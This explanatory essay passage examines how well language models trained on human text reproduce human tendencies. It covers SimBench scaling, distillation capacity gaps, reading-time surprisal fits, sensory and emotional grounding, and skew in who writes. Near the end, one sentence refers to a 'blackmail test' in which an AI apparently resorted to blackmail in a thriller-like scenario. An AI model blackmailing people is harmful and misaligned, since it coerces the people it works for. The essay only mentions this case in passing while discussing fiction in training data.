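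A model therefore does better to store what writers of each kind share and infer what is particular to an individual from the context, as in the mixture of writers. Famous authors are presumably an exception, because their words recur often enough to be worth storing.

This may be one reason why "digital twins" of real people drift towards the population average on new questions. When a person's record doesn't show how they would answer, the model can rely only on what people have in common. But a network with unlimited storage might do no better, because someone's past answers may not determine their next one.

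### Common tendencies before rare ones

A network also has to divide its limited room among the things that people share. Suppose that people choose one of two words 60 per cent of the time. A model that guesses evenly has a loss of 1 bit on each choice, while a model that knows the split has a loss of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

and so saves 0.029 bits per choice. How much this saves over the whole of training depends on how often the choice comes up. If it comes up once in 100,000 tokens, then 10 trillion tokens contain 100 million such choices, and knowing the split saves 2.9 million bits. If it comes up once in 10 billion tokens, there are only 1,000 such choices and the saving is 29 bits. (These frequencies are also illustrative.) The model would save slightly more by learning a single name that it otherwise finds 10 bits surprising, if the name appears three times.

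A common choice nudges the parameters repeatedly during training, so the network learns it early. A choice that comes up once in 10 billion tokens nudges them only occasionally, and the text in between may push them in other directions. The network may never learn it, even though a statistician who knew which cases to count could easily tell 600 out of 1,000 from an even split.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk text show how severe this competition can be. They trained networks on useful biographies mixed with seven times as much junk, showing each useful biography 100 times. These networks stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as networks trained on the biographies equally often without the junk. Raising the exposures to 1,000 reduced the shortfall from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.3. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced it to a factor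 of 2 with only 100 exposures, because the networks learned to use the token to identify text worth storing. For the same reason, a habit confined to one recognisable website might be easier for a model to learn than the same habit scattered across the internet.

Rare tendencies can still be worth learning if they are strong. Learning a 90/10 split saves 0.53 bits per choice, about 18 times as much as learning a 60/40 split. Most tendencies also affect more than one word, so the saving on a single choice understates their value.

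We should therefore expect small networks to pick up broad tendencies, and only large networks, if any, to pick up narrow ones. Even a network as small as GPT-2 has usable representations of emotion, and fairly small networks can predict how long people take to read a word, which the next section discusses. Both findings fit this expectation. A small network would be more likely to miss something narrower, such as how people misjudge some unusual kind of gamble.

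Over text as a whole, the gain from size is smooth. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, describe the loss of a model trained on text by the formula

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which for a good enough model is the entropy of the text. Enlarging the network shrinks only the term with N in it, so size alone can't complete the copy. The formula also doesn't reveal *what* the larger network has learned. A fall of a thousandth of a bit could come from a thousand rare human habits or from slightly better spelling.

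### Testing whether larger models predict people better

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, directly tested how model size affects the prediction of human behaviour. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers given by participants from more than 130 countries. The material includes moral dilemmas, opinion surveys, personality questionnaires and jokes to rate. The model has to predict what share of a group chose each answer, so SimBench measures population fidelity. One question offers a choice between two gambling machines. The first pays $26 with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise loses $1, while the second pays $21 or, occasionally, $23. The benchmark has 7,167 test cases about each dataset's participants as a whole and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

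The score for a prediction is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even split between the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 70 per cent of people choose the first of two options and the model predicts 60 per cent, the distance is 0.1. The distance for an even split is 0.2, so the model scores 50. A model that predicts 95 per cent scores −25. (In practice the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because people sometimes do split evenly, which would mean dividing by zero.)

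The test covered 45 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.80 out of 100. On average, one would have to move 19 per cent of its predicted answers to other options to match people's real answers, compared with 35 per cent for a prediction that split the answers evenly. Most of the models scored below 20. Ten models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than an even split. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so 40.80 doesn't show how well the best current models can do.

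The table gives scores for three families of open models, with the number of parameters in brackets (B stands for billion).

| Family | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −3.00 (0.5B), 8.84 (3B), 8.75 (7B), 11.92 (14B), 13.34 (72B) | −12.04 (3B), 6.36 (7B), 20.75 (14B), 27.61 (72B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.12 (8B), 1.21 (70B) | −0.15 (8B), 16.56 (70B), 28.40 (405B) |
| Gemma 3 | −16.17 (1B), −0.65 (4B), 7.66 (12B), 5.53 (27B) | −1.91 (4B), 18.62 (12B), 18.33 (27B) |

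Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly the same number of points. The instruction-tuned Llama models come close to this. They gained about 18 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and about 16 per tenfold increase between 70 and 405 billion. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes a much larger network. This would be expected if the tendencies a model has yet to learn are increasingly rare, although the pattern could have other causes.

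Base models are the better test of what pretraining copied, since instruction tuning raises scores where people agree and lowers them where people disagree. The trend with size is weaker among base models. Qwen's scores rose only 16 points over a 144-fold increase in size, and the largest Llama and Gemma base models scored lower than the next-largest ones. To run the 70-billion-parameter base models, Hu and colleagues compressed them to 4 binary digits per parameter, half as many as for the smaller ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this much compression cut the knowledge a model can store from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, so it may have hurt the large Llama. But Hu and colleagues found that compression made little difference in two smaller models, and it can't explain the Gemma result.

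Across eight models with published results, SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects, but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. With so few models, even the higher correlation is imprecise, and its standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.99.

The correlation fits the idea that a larger network can hold more of everything, including human tendencies. It could also arise if larger models had only learned more about people. The researchers asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, which a model can estimate from learned information about people, as a pollster would, without sharing their tendencies. As Yudkowsky's distinction implies, a high SimBench score is good evidence that a model can predict a population and much weaker evidence that it would behave like one.

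Letting models reason before answering made almost no difference to their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, 39.46, with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and other models' scores rose or fell by about a point. Perhaps reasoning doesn't help because it can't supply relevant knowledge that a model hasn't stored. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to reproduce answers that people give by rule of thumb.

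Models did best on survey questions about opinions and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. They also did worse on specific groups than on whole populations. Five of the best models lost 1.3 to 4.6 points on specific groups, and the drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by religious practice. The drop is consistent with networks that mainly store what people have in common. But Hu and colleagues chose questions on which the groups differed most, so it is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

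### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A teacher might also be too good for a small network to copy well. In distillation, where one network learns to imitate another, a better teacher usually produces a better student, but past a certain point further improvements to the teacher make the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the size of the student determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and found that this is a special case, because the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, which measures how good the teacher is. A teacher can therefore also become too good for its student by training for longer.

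They explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model in which the target is a sum of separate components. Suppose there are four components, each with a strength of 1, and the student can represent only two. Suppose also that neither network's total strength, the square root of the sum of the squares, can exceed √2. A teacher that represents only the student's two components can give each its full strength of 1, and the student copies them exactly. A better teacher represents all four, but has to reduce each to 0.71 to stay within the limit. The student then copies its two components at 0.71 and misses the others.

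Each network's error is its distance from the original, calculated in the same way as total strength. Moving to the better teacher reduces the teacher's error from 1.41 to 0.59 but raises the student's from 1.41 to 1.47. This is because the better teacher puts more of its strength into components the student can't learn, and less into those the student can. Busbridge and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in small networks on an artificial puzzle, provided the puzzle mixed easy cases with hard ones.

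A network that can represent only two of four components will miss the other two whoever teaches it. The capacity gap is the additional harm from a teacher that weakens the components the student could have learned. A teacher network can do this because it is an imperfect model of the text, and researchers judge the student against the text. Human text doesn't cause this harm, however complicated people are, because it is both what the student learns from and what researchers judge it against. In the example, a student that learned directly from the original would get its two components at full strength.

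The experiments support this reasoning. Given enough tokens, students that learned directly from human text did at least as well as those that learned from a teacher network, and did better unless the teacher suited the student exactly. These teachers supplied full probabilities for every token, which human writers don't. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that see only sampled text, but they haven't tested this.

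The capacity gap matters more for small models trained to imitate larger ones. Developers often train small models this way, including some in Google's Gemma family. These models learn about people indirectly, by copying the larger model's version of human writing. If developers want a small model to predict human text as well as possible, the best available model may be the wrong one for it to imitate.

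## How the amount of training text changes the copy

A network large enough to learn human tendencies still has to learn them from its training text, but more text doesn't always bring it closer to people. One well-studied tendency is that readers slow down at words they didn't expect. More training text at first makes language models better at predicting these delays, but some models predict them better after about 2 billion tokens than after 300 billion.

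### How reading times reveal what people expect

Psychologists measure how long people spend reading each word in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer times the gaps between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. According to surprisal theory, the delay at a word is proportional to its surprisal for the reader, so each halving of its probability adds the same number of milliseconds. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence for this from more than 2.2 million measurements of English readers, and reports that surprisal also predicts reading times in ten other languages.

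These studies require an estimate of how much a reader expected each word. Researchers can get one by asking people to complete the sentence and counting their answers. But Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that it would take many millions of people to distinguish reliably between two unlikely words. So researchers use a language model's surprisal instead and test it against reading times.

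They first fit a baseline regression, a formula that predicts each reading time from things like the word's length and its position in the sentence. Then they add the model's surprisal to the formula and fit it again. The log-likelihood of a regression is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the reading times people actually produced, and

gain in fit = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

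The larger the gain, the better the model's surprisal explains where people slow down. The gain depends on which words have higher surprisal than others. It isn't affected if the model's surprisal is half that of people for every word, because the regression estimates how many milliseconds each bit is worth.

This tests whether a model matches readers in general, not any one reader. It also avoids most of the contamination problem, because people don't notice delays of a few hundredths of a second.

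### The fit peaks early in training

Until about 2022, most studies found that models with a lower loss also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with larger models. They tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and from ten people whose eyes were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets of texts, each larger model fitted the reading times worse than the one before.

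Model families differed in their training text as well as in the sizes of their models, so Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the two influences. They used copies saved during the training of eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and learned from the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. For most of the models, the fit to human reading times improved until they had seen about 2 billion tokens and then declined. At the peak, size made no systematic difference. By 300 billion tokens, the models ranked exactly in order of size, with the largest fitting worst.

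Oh and Schuler then trained eight smaller networks, the largest of them the same size as the smallest Pythia, on about the first 21 billion tokens. Fit again peaked at about 2 billion tokens for the two largest. For some of the smaller ones, it peaked at about 4 billion and then levelled off. Below a certain size (two layers instead of the smallest Pythia's six, and a narrower network), smaller networks fitted worse at the end of training. These networks never learned enough to predict the words readers expect, so a network needs some capacity before too much text can worsen its fit.

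When Oh and Schuler plotted fit to human reading times against loss, models of all sizes fell along a single curve. Fit seems to depend on how well a model predicts text, whether that comes from more parameters or more training. A larger model trained on plenty of text moves further along the curve, past the point that best matches human readers.

The peak doesn't always come at 2 billion tokens. Oh and Schuler acknowledge that it might move if the baseline regression included word frequency, as many such regressions do. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained small GPT-2 networks that reached their best fit much earlier, in some cases at around 64 million tokens. The timing depended partly on how many tokens the network processed between updates to its parameters. On three of four sets of reading times, the peak came at about the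 time the network rapidly developed specialised attention heads, components that draw information from particular earlier words. Some of these heads track grammatical links, while others copy earlier text, so that if "Elvis Presley" has appeared once, they make "Presley" a more likely prediction the next time "Elvis" comes up.

Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether this change causes the decline by penalising two-layer networks for forming such heads. The penalty on grammatical heads generally left the networks with a better fit at the end of training, but the penalty on copying had mixed effects. In many cases the fit still declined, but by less. Switching off individual heads in networks saved around the time of the change had no reliable effect on the fit. The change may therefore be only part of the cause. It may allow the decline to begin, perhaps by making other things easier to learn.

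### Words that a model expects and a reader doesn't

Larger models went wrong mostly on names, other nouns and adjectives, where Oh and Schuler found that their surprisal was too low to account for people's delays. The regression can't repair this by making every bit worth more milliseconds. Suppose that readers lose 10 milliseconds at "must" and 40 at an unfamiliar surname. A small model gives the two words 2 and 8 bits, so a rate of 5 milliseconds per bit fits both. A large model also gives "must" 2 bits but gives the surname only 4. The best single rate is now 9 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 18 for "must" and 36 for the surname, too much for one and too little for the other. (The figures are invented, but the errors in the real data followed this pattern.)

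*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) proposes a simpler description, that larger models match readers less well on rare words of any kind. The study divided the words in four sets of reading data into five equal groups by frequency. In all four sets, increasing model size worsened the fit most for the rarest fifth. In their first 256 training steps, or about half a billion tokens, the Pythia models mainly learned to predict common words. Learning rarer words then improved the fit at first, since a model that rates every rare word as equally surprising predicts reading poorly. From about 4 billion tokens onwards, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones did, and kept improving until they predicted words that readers did not expect.

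Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where the next word is "Tupelo". A model trained on many biographies might give that word a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits of surprisal. A reader who has no idea where Elvis was born might give it one chance in a thousand, or 10 bits. (These probabilities are also illustrative.) After training on 2 billion tokens, a model may predict that a city comes next but not which one, much like the reader.

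More training makes a model worse at matching human reading times because pretraining teaches it to predict what writers write, while reading times depend on what readers expect. The two differ wherever a writer knows something that readers don't, which is often the reason for writing. A model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would reproduce how writers choose words, but it would still be a poor copy of how people experience reading them.

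Larger models also make more use of distant context. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to as few as nine tokens, surprisal at rare words rose most in the larger Pythia models. These models still predicted the rare words better than smaller models did, so they must also have learned stronger links between neighbouring words.

### How much text people and models see

An English-speaking child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 12, according to Oh and Linzen. At the same rate, the total would reach 150 million by 18, though a keen reader may encounter more. The Pythia models fitted readers best after training on 2 billion tokens, which is roughly ten times the 18-year-old's total, even allowing for tokens often being shorter than words. The full 300 billion tokens that Pythia was trained on are over a thousand times that total. Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, was trained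 on up to 15 trillion tokens, 7,500 times as many as the 2 billion at which Pythia fitted readers best.

The Pythia models were most human-like after training on far more text than a person reads, while Aoyama and Wilcox's small networks reached that point with less. So models aren't most human-like when the amount of their training text matches what a person reads. People also learn from seeing and doing things, and they forget most of what they read, whereas a model can sometimes memorise a passage after a few exposures.

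### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen argue that language models now predict text better than people do, which makes them poor models of human readers, for two reasons. Their long-term memory holds too many facts and phrases, and their short-term memory of the current text is nearly perfect. When a passage repeats, a model can give the words in the second copy probabilities close to one, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

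Good short-term memory may also explain why models process difficult grammar more easily than people do. In "The old man the boat", most people take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they realize it is the verb. Models show only a slight rise in surprisal on such sentences, possibly because they can keep both readings open at once. This problem differs from the "Tupelo" one because a reader can know every word in the sentence and still misread it.

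Developers could remove some of these advantages. Oh and Linzen suggest training models on no more text than a child encounters, making earlier words fade from the model's memory, or editing out facts that most readers don't know. They also suggest changing the training objective so that a model gets some credit for predicting a similar word. A model that predicted Memphis would then get a smaller penalty when the answer was Tupelo, much as a reader who only vaguely knows the answer finds any southern city fairly unsurprising.

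Several experiments have improved models' fit to reading times by favouring recent words or shortening the context, though Oh and Linzen cite one in which a human-like fading memory made the fit worse. They also cite more direct support for their account of long-term memory. Some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict the reading times of people who knew those subjects, but too much made the predictions worse, as one would expect if a model has to know about as much as the reader. Oh and Linzen still call the evidence for their account preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember.

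### Human-like expectations inside large models

A network processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers normally take its surprisal from the last one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) measures it at every layer of 21 open models with up to 66 billion parameters. One method, the logit lens, takes the activity at an earlier layer and skips straight to the network's final step, which turns that activity into word probabilities. Another method first adds a small trained adjustment for each layer. Neither method uses human data for training.

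The table gives the average gain in fit with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000, for layers at different depths. The figures are comparable only within a row. In the Maze task, readers choose which of two words can continue the sentence, so the task takes longer than ordinary reading. The N400 is an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
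|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking, newspaper editorials | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, same stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, one 2007 experiment | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

Early layers best predicted ordinary reading of these texts, and they improved most on the last layer for long and rare words. Self-paced reading times favoured early layers and Maze times favoured late ones, a difference that the text can't explain because both sets of times come from the same stories. Some N400 datasets also favoured early or middle layers. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally matched the human data as well as smaller ones or better, but they still did worse on the Maze times for these stories and on eye-tracking data in several languages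 other than English.

*The Depth of a Prediction* notes that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This favours larger models, which have more layers to choose from. It probably doesn't fully explain their good fit, because in many of the large models around 80 per cent of the layers did better than the last layer of any model in the same family. No single layer matches people in everything. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes later work in which shallow layers suited natural reading and deeper ones suited grammatically difficult sentences.

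Expectations that fit readers are still present part of the way through the network, and later layers turn them into better predictions of the text. So the decline doesn't show that models lose what they had learned about people. In that sense, it depends on which layer the expectations are read from. The last layer isn't faulty, since it is trained to predict the next word and does that better than the early layers.

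The information that survives in the early layers may also be fairly crude. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the earlier the layer, the more its surprisal resembled that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue that such simple statistics are the main influence on ordinary reading. They counted words and word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Single-word frequencies and bigrams correlated with reading times better than longer sequences did, and counting them in larger collections did not weaken the correlation. In three families of neural models, the copies that most resembled bigram or trigram statistics (a trigram model uses the two previous words) generally also fitted eye-tracking data best. The Pythia models resembled these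 statistics most after about 2 billion tokens, the same point at which Oh and Schuler had found their peak.

Michaelov and Levy attribute this to the speed of reading. The eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which is often too little time to combine it with everything that came before. The N400 comes later, so the brain has had more time to do this, and they point to research in which better models trained on more text predicted the N400 more accurately. If they are right, large models may now match the brain's later processing of a word better than its processing in the first quarter of a second.

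The evidence is correlational. Resemblance to bigrams and fit to reading times both rise and then fall during training, so anything else that peaks at about the same time, such as the burst of new attention heads, would also correlate with the fit. At their best, neural models also fitted reading times slightly better than the raw counts did, so readers may respond to something more than word sequences.

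Brain-scan studies that seem to show larger models are more human-like may use a method that favours size. Many of them predict brain activity from all of a layer's activations, and a larger model has more of these for the regression to use. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that, after controlling for this, larger models predicted both reading times and fMRI data worse. *The Depth of a Prediction* reports that even untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of the fit.

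Ignorance and haste could both explain why readers are surprised by "Tupelo". Oh and Linzen propose an experiment that might help separate the two. People would read sentences about facts and then say which facts they already knew. If people who know where Elvis was born don't speed up at "Tupelo", haste is the better explanation. If they do speed up, ignorance probably matters, although they may also have seen "Elvis" and "Tupelo" together more often.

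### Why larger models still predict people's choices better

Larger models scored higher on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the share of people who will choose each answer, and newer base models match people better on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments. These results are compatible with the reading studies, because knowing more helps a model predict what people will do but makes its surprise at a text less like theirs.

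Training a model on more text can improve its predictions of people's answers while making its surprisal a worse guide to where they slow down when reading. Suppose a survey asks 100 people where Elvis was born, and 50 say Memphis, 15 say Tupelo and the rest say something else. To predict these shares, it helps to have learned that he was born in Tupelo, that he is famous for living in Memphis, and that people mix up the two. A model trained on more text is likely to have learned all of this. But it will also give "Tupelo" a high probability in a biography of Elvis, so its surprisal will be low at a word that may slow down the many readers who don't know he was born there.

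The same can happen with choices. A model that takes the survey itself may answer "Tupelo", even if it could predict that most people wouldn't. So whether extra knowledge helps depends on whether the model has to predict people's answers or answer in their place.

One could apply the same distinction to reading by prompting a large model to estimate how surprising an ordinary reader would find each word, then checking whether its estimates predict reading times better than its own surprisal does. If they did, and kept improving with more training, the model would have learned what readers expect even though its own predictions no longer match theirs. If they didn't, the model might be able to predict which facts people lack but not how they read.

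## What human text leaves out

When a reader pauses at "Tupelo", nothing about the pause reaches the page. The same goes for most of what people sense, feel and do, and in pretraining on text a model can learn about these things only through what somebody wrote. In the notation of information theory,

I(H; M) ≤ I(H; T)

where H is some fact about the writers, T is the training text and M is the model trained on it. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For a given body of text, a larger network or a better training method can bring the left side closer to the right but never above it. (Developers can also open other channels, such as photographs or people's ratings of the model's replies.) How much this matters depends on how much of people's psychology shows in their text, which is often more than one would expect.

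### Bodies and senses

People blind from birth understand colour words much as sighted people do, so language can convey much about an experience to someone who has never had it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how far this goes by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from volunteers. The ratings covered seven general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each thing is, and how strongly people experience it through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

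Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023 or earlier, to see whether a model's ratings were as close to a person's as another person's were. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities (seven qualities for each of four models), they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six of those were GPT-4's.

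They offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe it. For example, someone who writes about opening a jar won't mention what their torso was doing. Alternatively, knowledge of movement may depend on moving, in which case more text wouldn't help.

Xu and colleagues gave the models a slightly different question from the one the volunteers answered. They first asked how far the models experienced a thing through their senses, but the models kept outputting that they had no body, so they asked how far *human beings* experience it instead. The ratings therefore measure what a model has learned about people's bodies, which is the easier part of the problem.

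Other researchers have recovered a surprising amount of sensory structure from text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) was an early attempt with colour. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. The best correlations with people's judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and for loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin. The pitch judgments were new, so they weren't in the models' training data. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

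Not all of the weaker figures are failures. The 0.57 for consonants is as good as one could expect, because two halves of the human group agreed at only 0.46. Marjieh and colleagues had no measure of human agreement for taste or timbre. The three best results came from stimuli with simple numerical descriptions. The models received each colour as a code such as #FF0000, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, so they could have estimated similarity by comparing the numbers. Music theory also explains octaves at length, but no comparable formula relates the timbre of an oboe to that of a bassoon.

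*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) measured whether six models had similar internal representations for the names of similar-looking colours. The names came from people and ranged from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0 and 0.2, usually highest in the early and middle layers. Matches between languages were much better, at 0.15 to 0.7. Yet a simple classifier could sort colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy using the layers that best matched human colour space. So the models hold information about colour but don't organise their representations around it, perhaps because a colour name like "olive oil" has more in common with other foods than with other greens.

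It is unclear how much training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities that people associate with vision. The strength of this association accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM 2. But in the similarity judgments of Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4's advantage was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's taste ratings agreed with individual people's ratings almost as well as those people's ratings agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5's agreed much less. Photographs don't show what things taste like, so GPT-4 had probably also learned more from text.

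Models may also have learned more about the body than their ratings show. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o mini further on people's ratings of words. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar in sensation and movement. The correlation for English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training on English ratings, and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ones. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. Sensory ratings alone can't teach a model how words relate to movement, so it must have drawn on knowledge it already had. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped far less, which suggests that much of the original error came from how the model turned its knowledge into a rating.

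### Feelings, habits and drafts

An employee who resents a request may still reply "Happy to help!" If resentful and contented employees wrote exactly the same emails, no amount of training on email would enable a model to tell them apart.

The usual reply is that causes the text doesn't state still leave traces in it. A model could infer resentment from a curt sign-off, or a hotel guest's annoyance from the opening of a review.

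The traces can also be evidence of an unstated cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that resentful people write 30 per cent of email replies, and that half of their replies include "as I said in my last email", compared with a tenth of everyone else's. A curt sign-off is as common as that phrase in each group, and within each group the two are independent. Each sign then appears in 22 per cent of replies. If the signs were independent overall, both would appear in 4.8 per cent of replies, but they appear together in 8.2 per cent. A model that represents their common cause will predict better than one that treats them as unrelated, even if no email mentions resentment. But haste could produce the same pattern, so the model may learn that the signs go together without learning why.

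Models' probabilities are linked to people's response and reading times, which suggests that even habits people don't notice can leave traces in text. People also use diaries and anonymous forums to write down many things they hide in company. Novelists write out their characters' secret thoughts, but these show only what the novelist imagines people hide.

Models still mention feelings less than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of awe or a favourite concert. The study sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings, and the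 other 18 models followed the same pattern.

The researchers then checked whether each kind of answer came up for the same words in models as in people. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better. The models' results matched one another much more closely than they matched people's, so noise in the models' answers doesn't fully explain the gap.

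When the researchers instead asked the models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, colour, morality and so on, the best model reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models can predict that people will find a word emotional, but they rarely mention the emotion themselves. Ordinary text may be partly responsible, because someone writing an article about justice doesn't record the anger the word stirs up. Post-training could also contribute, if it trains assistants to give dictionary-style answers.

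People can't report the causes of some of their judgments. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* uses stories of "moral dumbfounding", in which someone breaks a taboo without harming anybody. People strongly condemn such acts but struggle to explain why. Text contains the condemnation and the reasons people give afterwards. If the real cause is disgust, a model can learn to give the same judgment and the same misleading explanation without learning the process behind the judgment.

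Finished writing also leaves out the work that went into it. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a resignation letter omits the angrier drafts. Some of this work survives in forum threads where people solve a problem together and in the revision histories of computer programs. But programmers publish their mistakes far more often than people publish their deliberations about leaving a marriage, so a model has better examples of how people debug code than of how they make personal decisions.

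### Who writes

A body of text represents people in proportion to how much they write. Suppose a tenth of people are combative and each of them writes ten times as much as each of the others. Combative people would then produce 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent, of the text. A model that copied this text perfectly would write combatively about half the time, even though only a tenth of people are combative. For the same reason, text overrepresents lawyers relative to farm labourers, and people with free evenings and a keyboard relative to people without them.

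Human text also represents some countries more than others. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT models' answers to psychological measures with large datasets from around the world. The models most resembled people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The more a society differed culturally from the United States, the less the models resembled its people (r = −0.70). This is a failure of population fidelity if the models are meant to represent people other than Americans. The text may not be the only cause, because the companies and many of the people who shaped the models' replies in post-training were also Western.

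A model trained on little text from a society tends to fill the gaps with patterns from the societies its training text covers most. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* compares this to human stereotyping, in which people overgeneralise about groups they have rarely met.

A model can still portray people who are under-represented in its training text. In the mixture of writers, the skew changes p(writer), the model's starting assumption about who is writing, and the context can override that. If a kind of writer produces 1 per cent of the text, an opening that such writers are 100 times as likely to produce as others are raises the chance that one of them is writing to about 50 per cent. For example, when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 in Russian to name 330 colours, it used Russian's separate basic words for dark and light blue much as Russian speakers do. It was less reliable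 elsewhere: "turquoise" was its main choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. But Russian is a widely written language. For a group that writes very little, the model may identify the speaker and still predict their next words poorly.

Human text also describes invented people. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reports that books made up 4.5 per cent of the training mixture for Meta's first Llama model. Only some of those books were novels, but websites also contain fiction, and developers now publish few such figures, so the total share is unknown. Characters in novels commit murder and discover each other's affairs more often than real people do. This does little harm as long as the model can recognise the text as fiction. It matters more when the genre is unclear, as it may have been in the blackmail test, where a set of office emails had the plot of a thriller.

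AI now writes much new text. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing company Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI wrote about half of the new ones, a share that had been roughly level for a year. Detectors make mistakes, and half of new articles is much less than half of a training set, which also contains decades of older text. Developers can filter out AI-written text, though some add it on purpose.

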